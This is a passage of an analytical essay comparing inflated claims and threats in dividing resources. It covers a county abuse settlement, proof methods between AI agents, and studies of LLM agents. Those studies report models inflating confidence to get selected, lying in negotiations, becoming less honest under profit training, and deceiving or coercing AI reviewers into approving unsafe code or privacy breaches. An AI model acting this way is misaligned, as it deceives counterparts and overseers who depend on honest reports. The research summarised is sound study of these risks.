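Lawyers for the claimants opposed Hochman's request to stay the payouts. They told the court that many of their clients were gravely ill and that others had taken out high-interest loans against their expected payouts. MyNewsLA's *Judge Denies DA Hochman's Request to Stay Abuse Payouts* (2026) reports that they also objected to someone outside the settlement publicly calling their clients potential fraudsters. The lawyers have their own interest in prompt payment, but that doesn't make the hardship less real. Hochman said he was willing to clear verified hardship cases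 first.

A late claim without documents is not suspicious in itself. Sharman cites research that found victims of child sexual abuse first disclosed it at an average age of between 40 and 50. Children in custody could hardly collect evidence against their guards, and the county controlled the files.

On June 25, 2026, Judge Lawrence Riff refused Hochman's request to pause the settlement payments. The Daily Journal's *Judge denies DA's bid to pause $4B abuse settlement payouts* (2026) reports that he found prosecutors hadn't justified stopping them. He did not find that the claims were true. The county was due to start paying the first $600 million in early July. In June, the state bar charged two founders of Downtown LA Law Group, but for handling injury cases in states where they had no licence. None of those clients was part of the abuse settlements.

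Much of the dispute was about when to check claims. Hochman argued that money would be harder to recover from fraudsters once they had been paid. A liar who has spent the award can't repay it and has little left to lose. Checking before payment avoids this problem but makes every honest claimant wait. Paying part of each award at once and the rest after review would be a compromise, though it would still give some money to people with invented claims.

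### Claims about facts and claims about standards

All three cases raise some questions that an auditor could answer, at least in principle, such as whether a person was exposed to a certain product or whether an assault took place. They also raise questions that no investigation can settle, such as how much money is fair compensation for an assault, or whether a factory should be paid at all for not releasing a gas.

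The Garlock estimate shows how much the second kind of question can affect the result. For states where each company pays only its own share, the expert divided a claimant's total recovery by 36. For states where any company at fault may have to cover the whole loss, he instead subtracted what the trusts would pay. The same illness and exposures led to different debts because the states' laws differed on who should bear a loss.

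In court, the law determines which standard applies. In a negotiation there may be no agreed standard, so each party can choose one that suits it. Suppose A and B run a stall together and have 120 to divide. A worked 80 of the 120 hours, and B brought in 90 of the 120 in sales. A claims 80 because pay should follow hours, in A's view, and B claims 90 on the view that it should follow sales. Their claims add up to 170, even though an auditor would confirm both the hours and the sales figures.

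Fines can't deter this, because there is no lie to find. In the formula for random checks, q is zero, so no fine is large enough. Claims of need are similar, because an auditor can check that A has three children and a high rent, but not whether A's rent should count for more than B's contract.

Agreeing on a standard turns much of the dispute back into one about facts. If A and B had decided at the start to divide by hours, B's sales would be irrelevant and a timesheet would settle the matter. Agreement is easiest before either side knows which standard will favor it. Even an agreed standard may require judgement, as when a contract promises extra pay for "exceptional" work.

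This weakens one of the main arguments for considering threats the larger problem, which is that people can check many inflated claims. The argument is strong for loans and invoices but weak for compensation, credit for joint work and old grievances, where people often disagree about the standard as well as the facts.

### What AI agents could prove to one another

AI agents could check many claims against records that both sides signed at the time, and could do so without revealing business secrets. One method is a *zero-knowledge proof*, which uses cryptography to prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. An agent could use one to show that its signed invoices add up to at least 60 without disclosing its customers or prices.

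Two agents could also run random checks without trusting anyone to pick the claims fairly. Each would choose a secret number and send the other a sealed version that it couldn't change. They would then open both, and the sum would decide which claims to check. As long as one of them chose at random, the other couldn't predict the result. They would need a penalty for refusing to open a number, since an agent could otherwise back out when it saw that its own claim was next.

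But a signature shows only who signed a statement, not whether it is true. Two agents with the same owner can sign invoices for deliveries that never took place. An agent can also prove that it holds invoices for 60 while concealing that an insurer has already paid half of them, as in the Garlock problem. To prevent that, the agents need a shared record known to be complete, so that a missing payment stands out. Such a record is feasible for transfers within one payment system but much harder to keep for anything outside it.

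When the agents disagree about what a record means, another AI model could judge the dispute quickly, and perhaps cheaply enough to examine every claim instead of one in ten. But a claimant could look for the judge's weaknesses in advance by testing different versions of a false story on a copy of it. A judge built on the same model as one of the parties may also share that party's mistakes. The agents could limit these risks by agreeing on the judge before any dispute, keeping its exact version secret, and letting either side appeal to a person.

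A judge also needs some power over the losing side. The simplest way to provide it is to tie each agent to an owner who is liable for its fines. When a dispute is about need or desert, the owners also have to tell their agents which standard to apply, because better proof of the hours worked and the sales made would not settle the disagreement between A and B.

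## How people and AI agents respond to inflated claims and to threats

Experiments can help show whether negotiators' bigger weakness is believing inflated claims or giving in to threats. None of the experiments below tests both tactics on the division of an estate, so the comparison has to rely on several kinds of evidence, some of it rather indirect.

### People bargaining over claims they cannot all meet

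Gächter and Riedl (2005), in *Moral Property Rights in Bargaining with Infeasible Claims*, found that claims affect how people bargain even when they can't be enforced. Pairs of participants first earned unequal claims through a quiz, with the larger claim going to the better performer. The money available then fell short of the two claims combined, and the pair had to negotiate a division. Their claims still affected the opening offers, the concessions, how long the talks took and whether they succeeded. Nash's formula does not include claims, so if people bargained that way, nobody would gain by inflating one.

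In a companion paper, *Dividing Justly in Bargaining Problems with Claims* (2006), Gächter and Riedl compared these agreements with what people thought was fair. Impartial observers preferred the proportional division, but the bargainers' agreements came closest to constrained equal awards, which favours the smaller claimant. So claims mattered in the negotiations, but less than the observers thought they should.

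If bargainers followed that rule, only the party with the smaller claim could gain by exaggerating. But the experiment can't confirm this, because both sides knew the claims were true. It shows that people give weight to a claim they accept, but it didn't test how they respond when they suspect a claim is inflated.

Bolton and Karagözoğlu (2016) studied how hard and soft leverage interact in *On the influence of hard leverage in a soft leverage bargaining game: The importance of credible claims*. Hard leverage here means something like the ability to commit to a demand, and soft leverage comes from having a claim that the other side finds reasonable. The paper's lesson is that hard leverage works best for a party that also has such a claim. This fits the earlier point that a grievance makes a threat more effective. But committing to a demand is milder than threatening to do damage, so the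 experiment provides little evidence about extortion.

### Agents that exaggerate their confidence

AI agents also respond to the incentive to overstate. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, studied groups of six agents in which each agent proposed material to answer a web query and reported its confidence, from 0 to 1, that the material was relevant. A coordinator then used the two agents that reported the highest confidence.

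The researchers recorded each agent's initial confidence and then asked for it again, with the material and the evidence unchanged. When the agents knew that selection would benefit them, they reported confidence 0.218 higher on average than in a neutral repeat of the question. Of the agents eligible to cross the cutoff for selection, 95.8% did. Even the neutral repeat differed from the initial confidence by 0.185 on average, but such noise doesn't explain a shift this large in one direction.

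Four of the six agents were small models, two copies each of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, and the other two were copies of the larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Confidence is also only analogous to a claim, because an agent that reports 0.9 is making a prediction about its own work and isn't owed a place. But the incentive to exaggerate is the same as in a division, because a higher number brings a larger share of something scarce and the coordinator can't see the agent's true confidence.

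The obvious remedy is to reward accuracy. The researchers used a standard formula, the Brier score, which pays

1 − (r − y)²

where r is the report and y is 1 if the material proves relevant and 0 if it doesn't. An agent that overstates its confidence by d loses d² on average, so honesty is the best policy if the score is all it cares about. But if selection is also worth b, and the overstatement is enough to win a place, lying pays whenever b is greater than d². An agent just below the cutoff needs only a tiny lie, which costs almost nothing. Penalties that grow with the square of a lie had the same weakness in the division of an estate. Adding the score reduced the average exaggeration to 0.070, but 51.6% of eligible agents still crossed the cutoff.

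### The audited payment scheme

Zhou and colleagues' own solution, the *Audited Pivot Scoring Mechanism*, has four parts:

- The platform deducts from each agent's payment whatever the agent gains by being selected.
- A selected agent earns a credit if its material proves relevant.
- Each agent pays a charge equal to the value that the other agents lose because of it, judged by their own reports.
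- Each agent receives the Brier score for accuracy.

Suppose there is one place, worth 1 if the chosen material is relevant. A's true confidence is 0.6 and B reports 0.7. If A is honest, B gets the place and A is charged nothing. If A reports 0.8 and takes the place, it earns an average credit of 0.6 but is charged 0.7, because B's material would have been worth that much. It also loses 0.2² = 0.04 on the score. The lie therefore leaves A 0.14 worse off on average. A simpler scheme deducts the benefit of selection and awards the score, but leaves out the credit and the charge. Under that scheme, the same lie would leave A only 0.04 worse off.

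An auditor has to check whether the material is relevant, but only for a random sample of answers. If the auditor checks one answer in ten, the platform multiplies the credit and the score by ten for checked answers and awards neither for the rest. The average award stays the same, so an agent that cares only about averages still does best by being honest.

Zhou and colleagues tested the scheme with a tool that showed each agent the average payoff from every report it could make. Each agent then chose its own report. With the Brier score alone, reports differed from the agents' initial confidence by 0.325 on average, and 75.3% of agents crossed the cutoff. With the full audited scheme, these figures fell to 0.014 and 0.8%. The simpler scheme, which omits an extra penalty, reduced the difference further, to 0.007, but 2.1% of agents crossed the cutoff. The extra penalty was more useful in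 simulations with errors added to the payoff calculations. At one level of error, agents wrongly changed the selection 11.2% of the time under the full scheme and 18.6% under the simpler one.

This is encouraging, but much of the result came from the tool, which gave the agents a list of payoffs. They only had to pick the highest one, and under the audited scheme they did so 87% of the time. The researchers didn't test whether agents would be honest under the scheme if they had to work out the payoffs themselves.

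Using the scheme to divide an estate would also be hard. The platform has to know exactly what each agent gains from selection, and the payments don't balance, so somebody outside the group has to cover any shortfall. Rare checks also make individual payments erratic. When the auditor checked one answer in ten, payments varied 15 to 30 times as much as with full checking, and more than half of the rounds had no checks. An honest claimant who can't afford a run of bad luck may not want to take part. The scheme also needs an outcome that an auditor can verify, so it can't help with the disputes in which inflated claims are hardest to stop.

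### Lying in business negotiations

In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, agents could exaggerate only by changing a number. In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) had 13 language models negotiate with each other in free text, using exercises from business-school courses. In one exercise, a homeowner and a contractor negotiate a price. In the others, the two sides negotiate several terms of a job offer or of a licence for an invention. A judge model counted the lies and rated each negotiator's reputation, and it wasn't told which models were negotiating.

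The table shows the number of lies per 100 messages for nine of the models, without any extra software to help them plan.

| Model | All exercises | Price only | Several terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 39.9 | 24.0 | 47.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.9 | 35.4 | 33.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 32.9 | 37.6 | 30.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.7 | 50.4 | 23.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26.8 | 36.2 | 23.4 |
| GPT-5 | 22.6 | 28.9 | 19.6 |
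| Grok 4.1 Fast | 18.2 | 22.7 | 16.1 |
| Grok 3 | 16.1 | 35.4 | 7.9 |
| Grok 4 | 11.3 | 20.6 | 6.7 |

Most models lied more when only the price was at stake. The largest change was in a model not in the table, o4-mini-high, which went from 6.4 lies per 100 messages to 46.8. Zhu and colleagues suggest that most models lied more over price because a negotiator who wants a better price has to argue from costs, urgency or rival quotes, which the other side can't check. If so, the result supports the view that inflation gets worse as verification gets harder. Gemini 3 Pro was a clear exception and told twice as many lies when there were several terms to settle.

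Negotiators who lied more than their opponents also tended to get better results. Among 3,270 successful deals on several terms, a negotiator who told one more lie per message than its opponent got a share of the surplus that was 3.23 percentage points larger on average, or just under 4 on a surplus of 120. The gap in lying was usually smaller than one lie per message, and a gap of one standard deviation was associated with a share 1.86 points larger.

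Reputation was associated with a loss of points rather than a gain. Its coefficient, −22.79 points, is the difference between the worst possible reputation and the best, but actual reputation scores were much closer together. A difference of one standard deviation in reputation was associated with a loss of 1.77 points, about the same size as the gain associated with lying.

These results are associations, because nobody assigned negotiators at random to lie or tell the truth. The analysis controls for general differences between models and between exercises, so the results don't simply reflect better negotiators lying more. But a model may lie more when its opponent is giving way, in which case the weak opponent explains both the lies and the larger share. The judge may also give negotiators worse reputation scores for bargaining hard. Opponents never saw these scores, so a bad score can't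 have helped anyone win.

The analysis also leaves out failed negotiations. If some lies caused talks to collapse, those liars got nothing, and including their cases could shrink or remove the apparent benefit of lying.

### Training agents for profit

Agents may lie more if their owners train them to get good deals. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), pairs of agents haggle over goods such as rice and soap. The buyer has a maximum price and the seller a minimum, and there is always a price that would benefit both. In each round, both sides send a message and name a price. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint. If they don't trade within the time limit, both get nothing.

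A judge model rated honesty from 0 for outright lies to 4 for complete openness, with 1 for statements technically true but misleading. The researchers first tested five models without extra training, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. When only one side knew the other's limit, that side scored only 1.0 to 1.3. In one case, a seller that would have accepted $1.29 for a bag of rice asked for $1.95 and called it a fair price.

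Despite the misleading statements, the better-informed side consistently got less than half of the surplus, when in theory it should have taken most of it. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 played both sides and only the seller knew both limits, the seller got 29% of the surplus and the buyer 70%. The side that knew less made more ambitious offers, and the better-informed side gave way. So an agent that is willing to mislead isn't necessarily good at it, and counting lies alone would overstate the harm.

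Miceli-Barone and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, rewarding it only for profit. When they trained it as a buyer, it reduced prices by about 45% of the surplus, and its honesty score fell by 0.35. When they trained it as a seller, it raised prices by 35% or 47%, depending on the training method, and its honesty score fell by up to 0.72. Under the second method, the average price exceeded the buyer's maximum, so the untrained buyer lost money on its purchases.

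Worryingly, the model became less honest even though nobody told it to deceive. An owner who rewards an agent only for the size of its awards may get an agent that exaggerates. But part of the fall in honesty may reflect more extreme offers rather than more inventive lies. In an example from a later experiment, where one model learned both roles by playing against itself, the messages stayed as bland as before and only the offers became more extreme.

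Those agents also failed to reach a deal more often, which in some conditions destroyed up to 14% of the surplus compared with untrained agents. The sellers gained at the buyers' expense, but by less than the buyers lost. This supports the argument that exaggeration can waste an estate as well as redistribute it, at least when no rule imposes a result. The evidence comes from one small model that couldn't reason step by step before answering.

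### Deception and coercion against AI reviewers

The most direct comparison of the two tactics is *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026). The researchers instructed one agent to influence another by persuasion, deception or coercion, and compared the results with a baseline in which the first agent made an ordinary request. Six models played the influencer: Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.20 and Kimi K2.6. Three played the target: Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemma 4 31B. The main experiments produced more than 52,000 usable conversations.

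In three of the settings, the target was a reviewer who should have said no. The influencer wanted approval for a product feature that broke privacy law, for code with a security flaw, or for a scientific report with undisclosed departures from its registered plan. The reviewer could check the influencer's claims against the relevant documents.

Persuaders had to stick to the documented facts, while deceivers could make anything up. Coercers weren't supposed to invent facts, but they had tools to pressure the reviewer. For example, they could file complaints about its performance or take steps that endangered a named person's career. The reviewer saw an alert whenever a coercer filed a complaint, so the threats were credible.

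The table shows how many percentage points each instruction added to the approval rate, which was about 8% at baseline.

| Setting | Persuasion | Deception | Coercion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy review | +16.2 | +36.9 | −0.7 |
| Code review | +27.4 | +31.4 | +13.9 |
| Methodology review | +10.4 | +13.6 | +8.6 |
| All three | +18.9 | +31.2 | +5.7 |

Deception had the largest effect in every setting, and coercion had the smallest. In the privacy review, coercion had no detectable effect. All the figures are probably somewhat too high, because a baseline conversation ended with the reviewer's first decision, while an influencer could keep trying after a refusal.

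Coercion did poorly partly because some models refused to use it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused in 95% of the conversations in which it was told to coerce. Smith and colleagues therefore did a separate analysis of the conversations in which the influencer made a threat and broke none of its other instructions. In these, approval rose by 15 points overall and by about 30 points in the code and methodology reviews, but there was still no effect in the privacy review. However, this analysis compares a selected group of conversations with the baseline. A method that avoids the selection puts the effect of a threat at about 10 points, or 6 after a further correction. The equivalent figures for a false claim are 42 and 36, so the gap between the tactics isn't only due to models refusing to coerce.

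The threats themselves may not have achieved even that much. Almost every approval that followed a threat came in the reviewer's first reply or after the influencer had also argued its case. Claude Opus 4.6, which almost never made threats, won approval 18% of the time under the coercion instruction. Kimi K2.6 threatened in 98% of its conversations and did no better, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.20 threatened in all of theirs and did worse.

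Reviewers who refused after a threat usually called it coercion and said it had no bearing on their decision. Those who approved never gave the threat as their reason, but Smith and colleagues point out that some might still have yielded to the pressure and used the arguments to save face, as people do. The surrogate-goal experiments also included models that never gave in to threats, so some resistance seems to be common.

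Reviewers had much more trouble with false claims, even though they could check many of them. In the privacy review, deceivers who made at least one demonstrably false claim won approval 48% of the time, compared with 16% for those who made none. In the code review, the rates were much closer, at 48% and 44%. Most of the successful code-review deceivers who made no demonstrably false claim relied partly on statements that the documents neither confirmed nor contradicted, such as what kind of traffic would reach the software. The deceivers had no way of knowing these things, but the reviewers repeated them as facts.

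This result suggests that documents won't protect an agent from inflated claims if it accepts any claim the documents don't mention. A contract could show that a creditor had overstated a loan, but it might not contradict a claim about an undocumented verbal promise.

The three instructions produced overlapping tactics. False claims appeared in 57% of the persuasion conversations and 42% of the coercion ones, although the instructions for both forbade them. Some of these claims were probably honest mistakes. The figures for persuasion and coercion therefore partly measure the effect of false claims, and the true gap between deception and honest argument may be larger than the table shows.

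### Deception and coercion between equals

Reviewers have rules to apply and a good reason to ignore pressure. In the study's fourth setting, two assistants with no authority over each other had to arrange a meeting for the people they worked for. Each person's favourite time clashed with an important appointment of the other's, but one time always suited both reasonably well. This setting is much closer to a division, since one side could get its favourite time only at the other's expense.

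The influencer scored 1 for its favourite time, 0.5 for an acceptable one, and 0 for a bad one or no meeting. Coercers could file a damaging review of the other person, which they couldn't withdraw, or report the other assistant for misconduct.

| Instruction | Got its favourite time | No agreement | Influencer's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negotiation | 2.7% | 0% | 0.51 |
| Persuasion | 36.3% | 34.9% | 0.51 |
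| Deception | 69.7% | 13.4% | 0.78 |
| Coercion | 53.5% | 44.7% | 0.54 |

Coercers got their favourite time in more than half of the negotiations. But many of the other negotiations failed, and on average coercers did little better than agents that simply negotiated. Deceivers got their favourite time more often, and fewer of their negotiations failed.

The last two rows aren't a fair comparison because an error in the set-up gave coercers only 8 messages to reach an agreement, while the others had 12. Coercers were also told not to concede or suggest another time. All of their failed negotiations hit the 8-message limit, and some would presumably have succeeded with more time. Smith and colleagues therefore treat coercion's measured effect as a minimum and its failure rate as a maximum.

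Persuasion is a better comparison for deception, because both had the same time limit and similar instructions to hold out for the favourite time. Persuaders failed to reach agreement in 34.9% of negotiations and deceivers in 13.4%. Permission to lie therefore made holding out less likely to end in deadlock, presumably because the target believed there was a good reason for the demand. This is evidence against the worry that inflated claims will make negotiations collapse, although only one side had instructions to deceive. Two deceivers who both insisted on their favourite time might well have deadlocked.

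The results depended heavily on which model was the target. Under coercion, Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted the coercer's favourite time in only 13% of negotiations, and 83% ended without a meeting. Under deception, it accepted in 53%. Gemma 4 31B accepted in 79% of negotiations under coercion and 82% under deception, and GPT-5.4 mini in 73% and 84%. For those two models, threats were almost as effective as lies, even with the shorter time limit. It would therefore be wrong to say that AI agents in general resist threats but believe lies, since that describes the reviewers fairly well but only Sonnet among the three targets here.

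The study doesn't score the target, but one can estimate its losses from the same figures. If the target scores 1 for its own favourite time and 0.5 for the shared compromise, the two sides' scores add up to 1 for nearly every meeting, and both score 0 when negotiation fails. On that scoring, the target's average fell from about 0.49 in ordinary negotiation to roughly 0.15 under persuasion, 0.08 under deception and 0.01 under coercion.

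Deception was almost as bad for the target as coercion, but much more of the loss went to the influencer. Under deception, the target lost about 0.40, of which the influencer gained 0.27 and failed negotiations destroyed 0.13. Under coercion, the target lost 0.48, but the influencer gained only 0.03, and failed negotiations destroyed up to 0.45. People who worry more about threats would expect this pattern, in which the threats mostly destroyed value while the lies mostly transferred it. People who worry more about false claims can reply that the lies succeeded more often, and that a tactic that gains this much will spread.

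### Entitlements, stakes and carried-out threats

In these studies of AI agents, the two sides never started from an agreed statement of what each was owed. Neither assistant had a right to its favourite meeting time, and neither the buyer nor the seller had a right to any particular price. A false statement about costs or rival offers changes what the other side believes about the disagreement point, which differs from claiming a debt that doesn't exist. Agents might be more careful about a specific debt, because they know how to check it, or they might accept a false invoice more readily because it looks official. Gächter and Riedl's bargainers did have recognised claims but could not inflate them.

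The stakes were also artificial. A complaint about an AI reviewer's performance had no consequences outside the simulation, and the person whose career was in danger didn't exist. A model that suspects this can easily refuse to give in to threats. An agent managing real money for an owner who would bear the damage might have instructions to give in whenever that was cheaper. Models may also lie more freely in what looks like a game.

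Most of the agents met only once or kept no memory of earlier meetings. Repeated dealings would probably make lying less attractive, because a target that discovers one false claim can discount the next. The effect on threats is harder to predict. A target that always refuses gives others less reason to threaten it, but an agent that always carries out its threats may get later targets to yield sooner. If so, experiments with single encounters underestimate how well threats would work in repeated dealings.

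The scores also leave out the harm done by carrying out a threat. In the review settings, coercers used a tool to impose a penalty in 65% of their conversations, often before the reviewer made a final decision. In the scheduling setting, a damaging review stayed on a person's record even if the two sides later agreed on a time.

That omission could matter a lot. If negotiations over an estate of 120 failed as often as the scheduling ones did, deception would destroy about 16 on average and coercion up to 54. If each failed threat also caused damage of 50, as in the earlier example in which A loses 10 and B loses 40, the loss from coercion would rise to as much as 76. These figures are a guess. An experiment could measure the losses by giving agents true claims of 60 and 120, letting them inflate the claims or threaten each other, and subtracting the damage from their payoffs.
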